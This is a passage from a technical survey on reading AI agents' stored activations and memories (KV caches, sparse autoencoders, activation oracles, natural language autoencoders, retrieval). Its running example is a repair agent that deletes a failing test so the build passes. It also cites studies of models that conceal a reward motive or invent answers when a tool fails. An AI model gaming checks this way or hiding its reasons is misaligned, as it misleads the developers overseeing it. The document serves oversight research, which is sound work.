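If an agent stores its experience as numbers, a developer may still be able to read it with an activation reader. The reader takes no part in the agent's decisions, so using it doesn't reduce the agent's performance. The developer also needs to run it only on the entries that matter, such as those that led the agent to delete a test.

The strongest argument for this approach is that developers can return to saved activations months later and look for details the agent's notes left out, such as evidence that the invoice test was right. As translation tools improve, developers can use them to reread old activations, but no tool can recover details missing from a note. Unlike the designers of a concept bottleneck, developers also don't have to name the useful concepts in advance.

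The main weakness of a reader is that its translation can be wrong. Researchers have also tested most readers on activations from a single model run, and hardly at all on memory that an agent keeps between tasks.

### Recovering tokens from a cache

The simplest methods for translating stored activations into words recover the text that the model processed. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) is mainly about transferring a conversation from one model to another so that the second model doesn't have to reprocess it, but it also measures how much of the original text a cache contains.

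They took the numbers $x$ that a layer had cached for one token and multiplied them by a table of learned weights $W$, to estimate the vector $e_v$ that represents the token at the model's input. They then searched the whole vocabulary for the closest match:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\min_v\, d(Wx,\, e_v),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The first three rows below are for Kimi-VL, a model with a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens.

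| Layer | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 (the first) | 100% |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% |
| Layer 2 | 93.4% |
| Typical layer, all models tested | 50–80% |
| Worst layer of any model tested | at least 20% |

Recovery is perfect in Kimi-VL's first layer because the numbers cached there depend only on the token. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding text, and recovery is weakest around the middle of the network. Kvedaras and Rasymas used a deliberately simple method, so a better one could probably recover more.

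If the repair agent had saved its cache from the invoice episode, a developer could recover most of the test's code, the error message and the command that deleted the file, all of which an ordinary log would also contain. These tokens show what the agent read and wrote, but not whether it treated the test as unreliable, obsolete or merely an obstacle.

A cache contains more than the tokens. On one set of questions, the model Qwen3.5 begins 32% of its answers with a space, and Qwen3.8 never does. When Kvedaras and Rasymas gave Qwen3.8 a translated cache from Qwen3.5, it began 28% of its answers with a space. The prompts were the same, so the tendency must have come from something else in the cached numbers. Kvedaras and Rasymas saw only two tendencies carry over like this, both in one pair of models.

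The method also needs a separate entry for each token. In many recent models, some layers instead keep one fixed-size state for the whole prompt, and nobody can expand that state back into tokens. Qwen3.8-27B has 48 layers of this kind and 16 that still cache every token.

Richer readers mostly work on the residual stream, the main list of numbers that each layer of a transformer receives, adds to and passes on. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) explains that a single matrix multiplication per token and layer turns the residual stream into the cached keys and values. Recovering the residual stream from the cache is harder. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token but a layer caches only 2,048, so one layer's cache can't preserve everything. A team that wants to use these readers later should therefore save the residual stream as well. For a note of 1,000 tokens,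 saving the residual stream at one layer takes about 8 megabytes at 2 bytes per number.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoders that supplied the features for Stammer and colleagues' bottlenecks can also serve as activation readers. An encoder computes from the activation $h$ a strength $z_j$ for each learned feature, and a decoder adds up the features' directions $d_j$ in proportion to these strengths:

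$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j z_j.$$

The first part makes the sum resemble the original activation. The second part penalises active features, so that most strengths end up at zero.

Suppose the first three numbers of the repair agent's stored vector are 0.82, −1.37 and 0.05, and the autoencoder has learned two features. One has direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) and is active when a test fails. The other has direction (0, −1, 0) and is active when a program deletes a file. If their strengths are 1.4 and 0.25 and $b_d$ is zero, the weighted sum of the directions is (0.84, −1.37, 0), which is close to the original. A developer could then read the vector as a strong signal that a test failed and a weak signal that a program deleted a file.

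Training doesn't name the features, so a person or a language model has to propose names based on the situations in which each feature is most active. Checking whether features match real concepts requires a task where researchers know which concepts the agent needs.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a task of this kind, the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent is a small transformer with six layers. It sees a board of nine objects and moves them one at a time into four buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts each shape, and an object's colour and position make no difference. Each episode uses one of two rules:

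| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

Nobody tells the agent which rule applies, but it can learn this from the response when it tries a bucket from one rule, because no shape has the same bucket under both. Tan and colleagues froze the agent's parameters after training, so it could adapt during an episode only by using its record of up to eight earlier attempts. It often tried one rule first and switched after a rejection.

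The researchers saved the agent's activations at the moments when it chose a move, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. They added a third part to the training objective, which rewards features that also predict the agent's preferences among its possible actions:

$$\alpha\, \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

Here $\ell$ lists the agent's scores for its actions and $G$ is a linear map from the features to those scores.

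To compare the features with known concepts, Tan and colleagues computed each feature's precision, the share of decisions with the feature active in which the concept was present. For each concept, they selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8. They measured recall as the share of decisions involving the concept in which at least one selected feature was active. On 10,000 activations that the autoencoder had not trained on, average recall was 78.5% for the four shapes and 100% for the four buckets.

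These figures look better than they are. When at least one of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3% of the time on average, although each feature on its own was at least 80% precise. The features tend to be right about the same decisions but wrong about different ones, so their errors add up. An average bucket accounts for a quarter of all decisions, so 51.3% is about twice the chance rate. For shapes, the figure equivalent to 51.3% was 72.2%. The extra training term also pushes the features to predict the agent's action, which includes the bucket.

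Some individual features were easier to interpret. One was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. That fits an agent trying out rule 2 before it knows which rule applies. Another was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2. This move consistently succeeded, which fits an agent that has already identified rule 1.

Tan and colleagues measured eight concepts, which were the shapes and the buckets. They did not measure how well any feature represents "rule 1 applies", so the evidence for that concept is a set of selected examples. A developer examining the repair agent could face the same gap, finding clear features for "rounding test" and "delete" but none for "this test is wrong", the concept that would explain the deletion.

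### Asking a language model about activations

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only in terms of a fixed list of features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer in ordinary language when asked questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start from a copy of the model whose activations they want to read. They insert saved activations into the copy's input, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?"

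The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After an early layer, the system adds the saved activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at that placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The added vector always has the same length as $h_i$. If $h_i$ has length 10 and the saved activation has length 200, the system shrinks the saved activation by a factor of 20. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, so this scaling gives them a comparable effect.

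Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples came from conversations in which an assistant had hidden instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the assistant's tone or rules. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle received the activations of up to 20 tokens and had to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 processor-hours on a newer type for one with 70 billion.

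The researchers then tested whether the oracles could find information that was missing from the text. They used 20 versions of a model that had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. From activations on prompts that did not contain the word, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier tool for reading activations managed 4%. In another test, models followed a hidden instruction given to them in encoded form, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of three tests of this kind, methods that only prompt the model did better than the oracle.

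Other models had learned invented biographies of 100 people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for the openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

The oracle recovered secret words and biographies that these models had learned in training and stored in their parameters. An oracle might therefore also reveal what an agent has learned through further training. If the repair agent had learned the lesson "delete a test that survives two edits" this way, no note would record it, but an oracle might identify it from the activations on the next failing build.

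A developer could also compare the agent before and after a month of learning. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on narrow kinds of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's on the same harmless prompt. The oracle could identify the subject of the training from the difference about as well as a method designed for the purpose, although it had not been trained on such differences.

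Accuracy is still too low for a developer to rely on one answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty. If asked why the repair agent deleted a test, an oracle would probably give a plausible reason whether or not the activations contained one.

### From activation to words and back

A question can bias an oracle's answer. For example, asking "Did the agent think the test was unreliable?" can make a yes more likely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to read activations without asking a question.

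Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the method has no right answers to train on. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, explains that the method instead counts a description as good if a second model can use it to reconstruct the original activation.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description $z$, usually in four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the description and produces an estimate of the activation, $\text{AR}(z)$. Training reduces the average squared error,

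$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2.$$

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and saved the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 read each shortened text and summarised the information a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbaliser then learned to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The summaries are one model's guesses about what another model computes, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

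They report success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4.

The verbaliser then improves by reinforcement learning. In the version for openly available models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into numbers, and a smaller error earns a higher reward. Training makes descriptions more likely if their reward is above the group's average. Suppose the verbaliser describes an activation of the repair agent in three ways, and the average squared distance between activations and $\bar{h}$ is 0.80:

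| Description | Squared error | FVE at this error |
|---|---|---|
| Text about software | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| A failing test in billing code | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| A failing test that a coding assistant is about to delete | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The average error is 0.36, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write the last description and less likely to write the first. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time, by ordinary training on its errors. By the end of training, the fraction of variance explained had risen to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still left 20 to 40% of the variation unexplained.

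$\mathcal{L}$ does not require the descriptions to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some became garbled while reconstruction kept improving, so the researchers also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to depend on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the descriptions contain many false claims about the input text.

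### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so a developer can edit a description and see whether the edit changes the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line.

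The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the resulting activations, $\Delta$. They then added this difference to the model's own activation at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\, \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

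The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings and the most common rhymes were "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

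The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely. That explanation fits another experiment less well. A system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random vector had less effect. The researchers note that the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and that they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

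These experiments suggest that a developer could correct a vector in an agent's latent memory by editing its description in words. The developer could read "this test is unreliable", change it to "this test is reliable", and add the difference to the vector. Nobody edited a stored memory in these experiments. Because the method works half the time, a developer would also need to check the result of every edit.

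Reading everything this way would also take a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading one layer of a 1,000-token note would take about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in a text of more than about ten thousand tokens. A developer would do better to read only a few positions, such as those just before the agent deleted the test. Training also takes a lot of computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors.

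### Looking up similar activations

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, question whether readers need this training. Their system, HARP, requires no training. It stores about 26 million activations from some 3,900 ordinary documents, each with the text around the token that produced it. To interpret a new activation, a language model searches this collection for similar ones and reads their contexts. This is a form of case-based reasoning in which each case is an activation and the text it came from.

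A single activation can contain several concepts, and the strongest one would dominate every search. HARP therefore removes each concept after finding it. It first subtracts the average activation of the collection from the target, which leaves a vector $a$. The language model looks for a theme that the retrieved texts have in common, and the system averages the activations that fit this theme and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u$, which the system subtracts from the target:

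$$a' = a - (u^\top a)\, u.$$

It then searches again with $a'$. If the theme no longer appears in the results, HARP accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

Suppose for simplicity that the repair agent's activation has only two numbers, (3, 2). The most similar stored activations come from texts about failing tests, and their direction is $u$ = (1, 0). Subtracting the part of the activation along $u$ leaves $a'$ = (0, 2), and the next search might find texts about deleting files. The developer learns both concepts and can read the texts behind each. An oracle or a verbaliser doesn't provide such texts as evidence for its answer.

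Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and with the oracle of Karvonen and colleagues, all on versions of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Name the user's gender, as learned by the model | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Detect a given concept | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
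| Detect it among closely related texts | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |

The last two rows give the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The oracle's 80% is far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues measured, partly because this test also accepted related words, such as "fire" for "flame". HARP needed only one search for the secret words.

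Based on these results, Balasubramanian and Feizi compare trained readers to a "lossy database". Training compresses a large collection of activations into a fixed network, and concepts rare in the collection may get lost. HARP keeps the collection itself, so developers can extend it at any time. For example, the first collection contained too few legal texts to interpret activations from bills in the US Congress. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this, and HARP then found more of the bills' main concepts than either trained reader did. But Balasubramanian and Feizi chose those documents with this test in mind, and the trained readers had no equivalent help.

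The comparison also left out natural language autoencoders, so it doesn't show that retrieval can replace every trained reader. HARP can find only concepts that correspond to one or a few directions in activation space. It also needs several calls to a language model to answer each question, so it is more expensive to use than an oracle.

A team could build such a collection from the repair agent's history by saving some activations from every episode with the matching lines of the log. When the agent deleted a second test, a search with its current activation might return the invoice episode, and the developer could read what happened. If the collection contained nothing similar, the search would still return the closest entries, and the developer would have to recognise that they were irrelevant.

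### Which readers researchers have tried on lasting memory

| Reader | What it read | Did a model use these numbers again later? |
|---|---|---|
| Token recovery | Caches of prompts | Caches like these, yes: in later turns or in another model |
| Sparse autoencoder (hidden rules) | Activations saved from finished games | No |
| Activation oracles | Activations from single prompts | No |
| Natural language autoencoders | Activations from single texts or conversations | No |
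| HARP | Activations from single texts | No |

Token recovery comes closest to reading an agent's memory, because systems keep and reuse caches, though usually only within one conversation. HARP's collection is permanent, but it contains ordinary documents, not an agent's own experience. NextMem's decoder reads a memory meant for later tasks, but it restores the original text without describing how the agent interpreted it. None of the studies in the table tested a reader on memory that an agent had built up over many tasks.

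A reader that works on single runs may fail on a memory like FocusMem's. Its vectors come from a trained compressor, not from a layer of the model in an ordinary run, so an oracle would never have seen anything like them. But oracles have worked on differences between activations, which gives some reason to expect that they can handle unfamiliar vectors.

Changing the model causes another problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their readers seem to keep working on further-trained versions of the same model, but they did not study this carefully. If the repair agent's developers switched to an unrelated model, they would need a new reader and probably new vectors, but they could keep written notes.

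The choice of layer also affects what the descriptions reveal. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, a reader just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned a model's hidden motive, but a reader two-thirds of the way through did not. Saving activations from only one layer therefore limits what anyone can read later. For the repair agent, it would be safer to save activations from several layers at important moments, such as every deletion, and store them with the log entry.

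## Whether the readable version tells the truth about the agent

When a developer reads that the repair agent considers a test unreliable, the description may mislead them in two ways. The store may not contain that conclusion, so a developer who trusts the description will try to correct a belief the agent never had. Or the store may contain the conclusion but the agent may not use it, so correcting the record will improve the file without stopping the agent from deleting tests.

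Inaccurate descriptions are mainly a problem for activation readers, because written notes need no translation. Current activation readers usually get the subject right but many of the details wrong. Any kind of store can contain records that the agent doesn't use. Agents clearly rely on full records of past episodes, but it is less clear how much they rely on the short lessons they draw from those episodes.

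### Why training tolerates false claims

In a natural language autoencoder, a description counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that passing this test shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it explains the activation.

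They prefer tests that intervene in the model. Earlier researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that an internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not stood for Texas, the change would probably have had some other effect. The reconstruction score offers no comparable check, because the model that grades the description was trained together with the one that wrote it.

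Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened in some of their experiments, for example by changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description and adding the resulting difference to the model's activation. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added numbers encode the edit, so the model may simply have responded as if its prompt had mentioned a penalty. The result shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether it represents a belief, an instruction or just a tendency towards certain answers.

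Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well reconstruction separates true descriptions from false ones. The experiment used a released verbaliser and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and activations from 40 real conversations. The reconstructor scored the verbaliser's description of each activation against up to eight alternatives. The score of a description $c$ was the cosine between the real activation $h$ and the one rebuilt from the description:

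$$\text{score}(c; h) = \cos(\text{AR}(c), h).$$

This set-up favours the method, because the score uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Another language model then rewrote it to make one, two or four of its claims false, leaving the rest unchanged. The original won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against these versions, while guessing would win 50%. When only one claim was false, it won 60.2%, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes chance. In one example, the description contained nine claims, and the false version changed only "trademark" to "copyright" in the claim that the user was asking about trademark compliance.

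A little geometry explains why this costs so little. The rebuilt activation already misses the real one by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, the new error is about

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees},$$

so the false word adds only 0.06 degrees. A description of a different conversation adds 23.86 degrees. A light rewording that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much as the falsehood. For the repair agent, "about to delete the rounding test" and "about to repair the rounding test" would probably get nearly the same score.

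The result comes from one released pair of models and depends on the verbaliser's original description being true. If that description was wrong about trademarks, the experiment compared two false claims, and a result near 50% would be unsurprising. Denamganaï tested only claims that can be checked against the conversation, so a developer could have caught these errors by rereading it. The experiment does not show whether the method does better or worse on claims about what a model intends, such as "the agent sees the test as an obstacle".

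Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reaches a similar result by changing claims one at a time. If $\tilde r(z)$ is the reconstruction score of description $z$, from 0 at chance to 1 for a perfect match, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ changed to an alternative, then the claim's grounding is

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

Suppose a description of the repair agent's activation scores 0.84, and changing "rounding test" to "login test" lowers the score to 0.83. The grounding is 0.01, so the reconstruction hardly depends on which test the description names.

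Descriptions from a released verbaliser scored 0.84 overall, but only about 2% of their 1,517 specific claims had a grounding above 0.05. The true share is probably higher, because the method for measuring grounding found the topic only 28% of the time in a control where the activation certainly contained it. The overall score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject.

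In small artificial models, Dingeto also found verbalisers and reconstructors that had settled on false wording as a private code. Reconstruction depended on that wording, but far less when the reconstructor had been trained separately. Denamganaï looked for such a code in the released pair and found little sign of one. When an outside model reworded the descriptions, the rebuilt activation typically moved only 2.1% of the way towards that of another conversation. A private code therefore doesn't explain the errors in that experiment.

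### How much readers invent

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a language model to split each description of an activation into single claims and check them against the text that had produced the activation. Across four released verbalisers, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. For a text explaining that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, the verbaliser's description had the right topic, a person's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

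Not all of these claims are false. A claim counts as unsupported if it isn't in the text so far, so "the assistant is about to delete the test" could be unsupported and still be true of the model. The high percentages also cast doubt on the assumption behind Denamganaï's comparison, since the verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B had the highest share of unsupported claims, at 92.6%.

The descriptions were still useful enough that a judge given only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can also contain information that a model holds but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from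 descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

Another of their tests resembles the case of a repair agent that falsely reports a fault as fixed. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the episodes in which it invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge raised a false alarm on only about 1% of honest transcripts. The descriptions revealed inventions much more often in some training runs than in others.

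Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce invention, because removing a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one. But invention remained substantial and did not decrease. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, an index that combined unsupported claims with writing faults rose as reconstruction improved. An invented name can still help the reconstructor, because it conveys that the text is about somebody's name, and the training does not separately penalize a wrong name.

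Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. A deletion mentioned in the descriptions of ten neighbouring tokens is better evidence than a test name mentioned in one of them. But all ten descriptions come from the same reader, so they may repeat the same mistake.

### What readers miss, and how confident they should be

A reader is itself a language model, and Lek and colleagues cite research showing that its descriptions can reflect its own knowledge. A reader that knows many projects have unreliable tests might write "unreliable test" for that reason alone. The risk is probably greater when the agent has learned something since the reader was trained, because the reader may then describe what the original model would have computed.

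Readers also miss information in layers they aren't given. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reader on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested it on versions of the model that withheld a secret word. For six of these words, the reader revealed the secret more reliably when given an earlier layer, on which it had not been trained. A reader that receives 28 layers at once did better on these words. It also more often detected concepts that the experimenters had inserted at an early layer.

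The activations may not contain the answers to some questions. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether activation readers could explain why a model had made a mistake. They marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question as if it were correct, and the readers had to reveal whether the mark had caused the wrong answer or the model would have given it anyway. After the first 100 training steps, neither more training nor better inputs improved performance on this test. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several activation readers were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour. To learn whether the repair agent would have left the test alone if only one edit had failed, a developer would do better to rerun the episode with one failed edit.

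Reliable confidence estimates would make these errors easier to handle, but activation oracles don't provide them, and the reconstruction score is a poor substitute. Denamganaï compared descriptions only within the same conversation, whereas a developer would need one threshold for all conversations. A true description of a long, confused conversation might score 0.80 and a false description of a simple one 0.90. A threshold of 0.85 would then reject the true description and accept the false one.

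A dishonest writer can also exploit the score. Dingeto let an adversary edit false descriptions so that they scored higher but stayed false, and the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for lying.

### Making descriptions more accurate

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor, which has to output a single activation and so can't express that a description leaves several possibilities open. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly rules out north and south. East and west average to zero, just as all four directions did, so the reconstructor can do no better than before and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and informative claim.

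Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, a description that rules out north now settles the matter, and the verbaliser earns a reward for it. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or failed to support:

| Model | Released verbaliser | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
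|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | (none tested) | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions and had fewer writing faults. Most of their claims still lacked support, so a developer would have to check these descriptions as carefully as any others.

For the last 50 of 550 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbaliser for accuracy. A language model compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, and scored it from 1 to 9. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the verbaliser became less sensitive to concepts that the experimenters had inserted into the activations. In earlier runs they had penalised false claims throughout training, and the verbaliser learned to avoid false claims by being vague. For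 example, for a notice about an event run by a university's Korean language programme, it wrote of an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation".

The accuracy reward doesn't cover the claims developers most need checked. The judge is instructed to give neither credit nor penalty for claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. If an agent deleted a test, the reward would therefore correct a description that named the wrong test, but not one that invented a reason for the deletion.

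Longer training doesn't solve this either. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving and the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words, but they became less informative about how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may drop details that help little with reconstruction to make room for ones that help more, such as the wording of the text. A team that wants to know why its agent deletes tests should therefore choose its reader by how well it answers that kind of question rather than by its reconstruction score.

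Dingeto changes the agent's model instead of the reader. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors while the model is training and has them read chosen facts from its activations. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is its ordinary loss for predicting text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$ is the predictors' error and $w$ sets how much that error counts. The model thus learns to keep the chosen facts in an easily readable form. Developers then throw the predictors away and train a fresh probe to read the facts, which shows that the information is really there.

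On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, this training raised the ordinary loss by about 0.01, which may be due to chance. An independent probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% on a model without this training. When the adversary had edited the false claims, the probe succeeded 95% of the time on the trained model and 51% on the ordinary one, which is no better than guessing. A newly trained verbaliser described the chosen facts correctly less than half the time, so a developer would use the probe to check the verbaliser's claims.

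RECAP requires developers to choose the facts in advance, as the designers of a concept bottleneck do. For the repair agent, they might choose "a test file has disappeared" and "the test agrees with the specification", and they would need labelled examples of both. If the agent keeps changing its parameters as it learns, developers also need to check the probe regularly. Dingeto found that probes fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps, although the information was still present. A simple linear correction, fitted to activations from the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs, restored the probes without new labels.

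### Whether agents use their lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents use what they store in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They examined ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory with 13 language models in nine environments, including household tasks, websites, mathematics and factual questions. They distinguished raw experience, which consists of full records of past episodes, from condensed experience, the short lessons that agents draw from such records. They then disturbed each kind and watched whether the agent's success rate changed:

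| Change | Kind of experience | What the repair agent might read |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Both | The heading "Past experience" with nothing below it |
| Irrelevant | Both | A case about an expired certificate, or a remark about art |
| Shuffle | Raw | "Build passes", followed by "deleted the failing test" |
| Corrupt | Condensed | "This ERROR is unreliable" |
| Filler | Condensed | A row of meaningless symbols |

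Altering the agents' raw experience usually hurt their performance a lot. On household tasks, G-Memory with GPT-5.2 succeeded 75.4% of the time, but only 47.0% when the experimenters shuffled the steps in records of its own earlier episodes. With Qwen3-235B, irrelevant example episodes lowered the success rate from 78.4% to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6%. Larger models performed better overall, but changing their lessons affected them just as little.

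To check whether the lessons seemed unimportant only because the agents also had full records, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Its success on four websites fell when they removed the lessons, but changed little when they replaced them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or rows of symbols. They conclude that the agent benefits more from having some text where the lessons would go than from what the text means.

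One of the three proposed causes is that the lessons are often vague or don't fit the situation. On a shopping site, for example, a lesson advised against opening an order's details when the total was already visible. The agent followed this advice and failed to report a refund correctly. Without the lesson, it opened the order and succeeded.

Another cause may be how the model processes its prompt. Zhao and colleagues used gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the output, to estimate the influence of each part of the prompt. Lessons had little influence in any layer, while the record of the current task dominated the later layers. The remaining cause is that models can do some tasks without any experience. On a set of factual questions, ExpeL scored 62% normally and 63% to 65% under every disturbance, including disturbances to its raw experience.

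These results don't establish that agents ignore their lessons. An agent may use a lesson and still not need it, because it has the same information from another source. Suppose the repair agent can read both the invoice case and the lesson "this test is unreliable":

| What the agent reads | Probability that it deletes the test |
|---|---|
| Case and lesson | 0.80 |
| Case only | 0.79 |
| Lesson only | 0.78 |
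| Neither | 0.20 |

Removing the lesson lowers the probability by 0.01 and removing the case lowers it by 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.60. A developer who tested each removal separately would wrongly conclude that neither record mattered. The model's general knowledge can make a lesson redundant in the same way. For example, one of ExpeL's lessons was to refine a search that keeps returning the wrong results, which a capable model would do without the lesson.

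Redundancy explains the ReasoningBank results less well, because success fell when the lessons were removed. But each website had only 106 to 187 tasks, so chance alone could change a success rate by several points.

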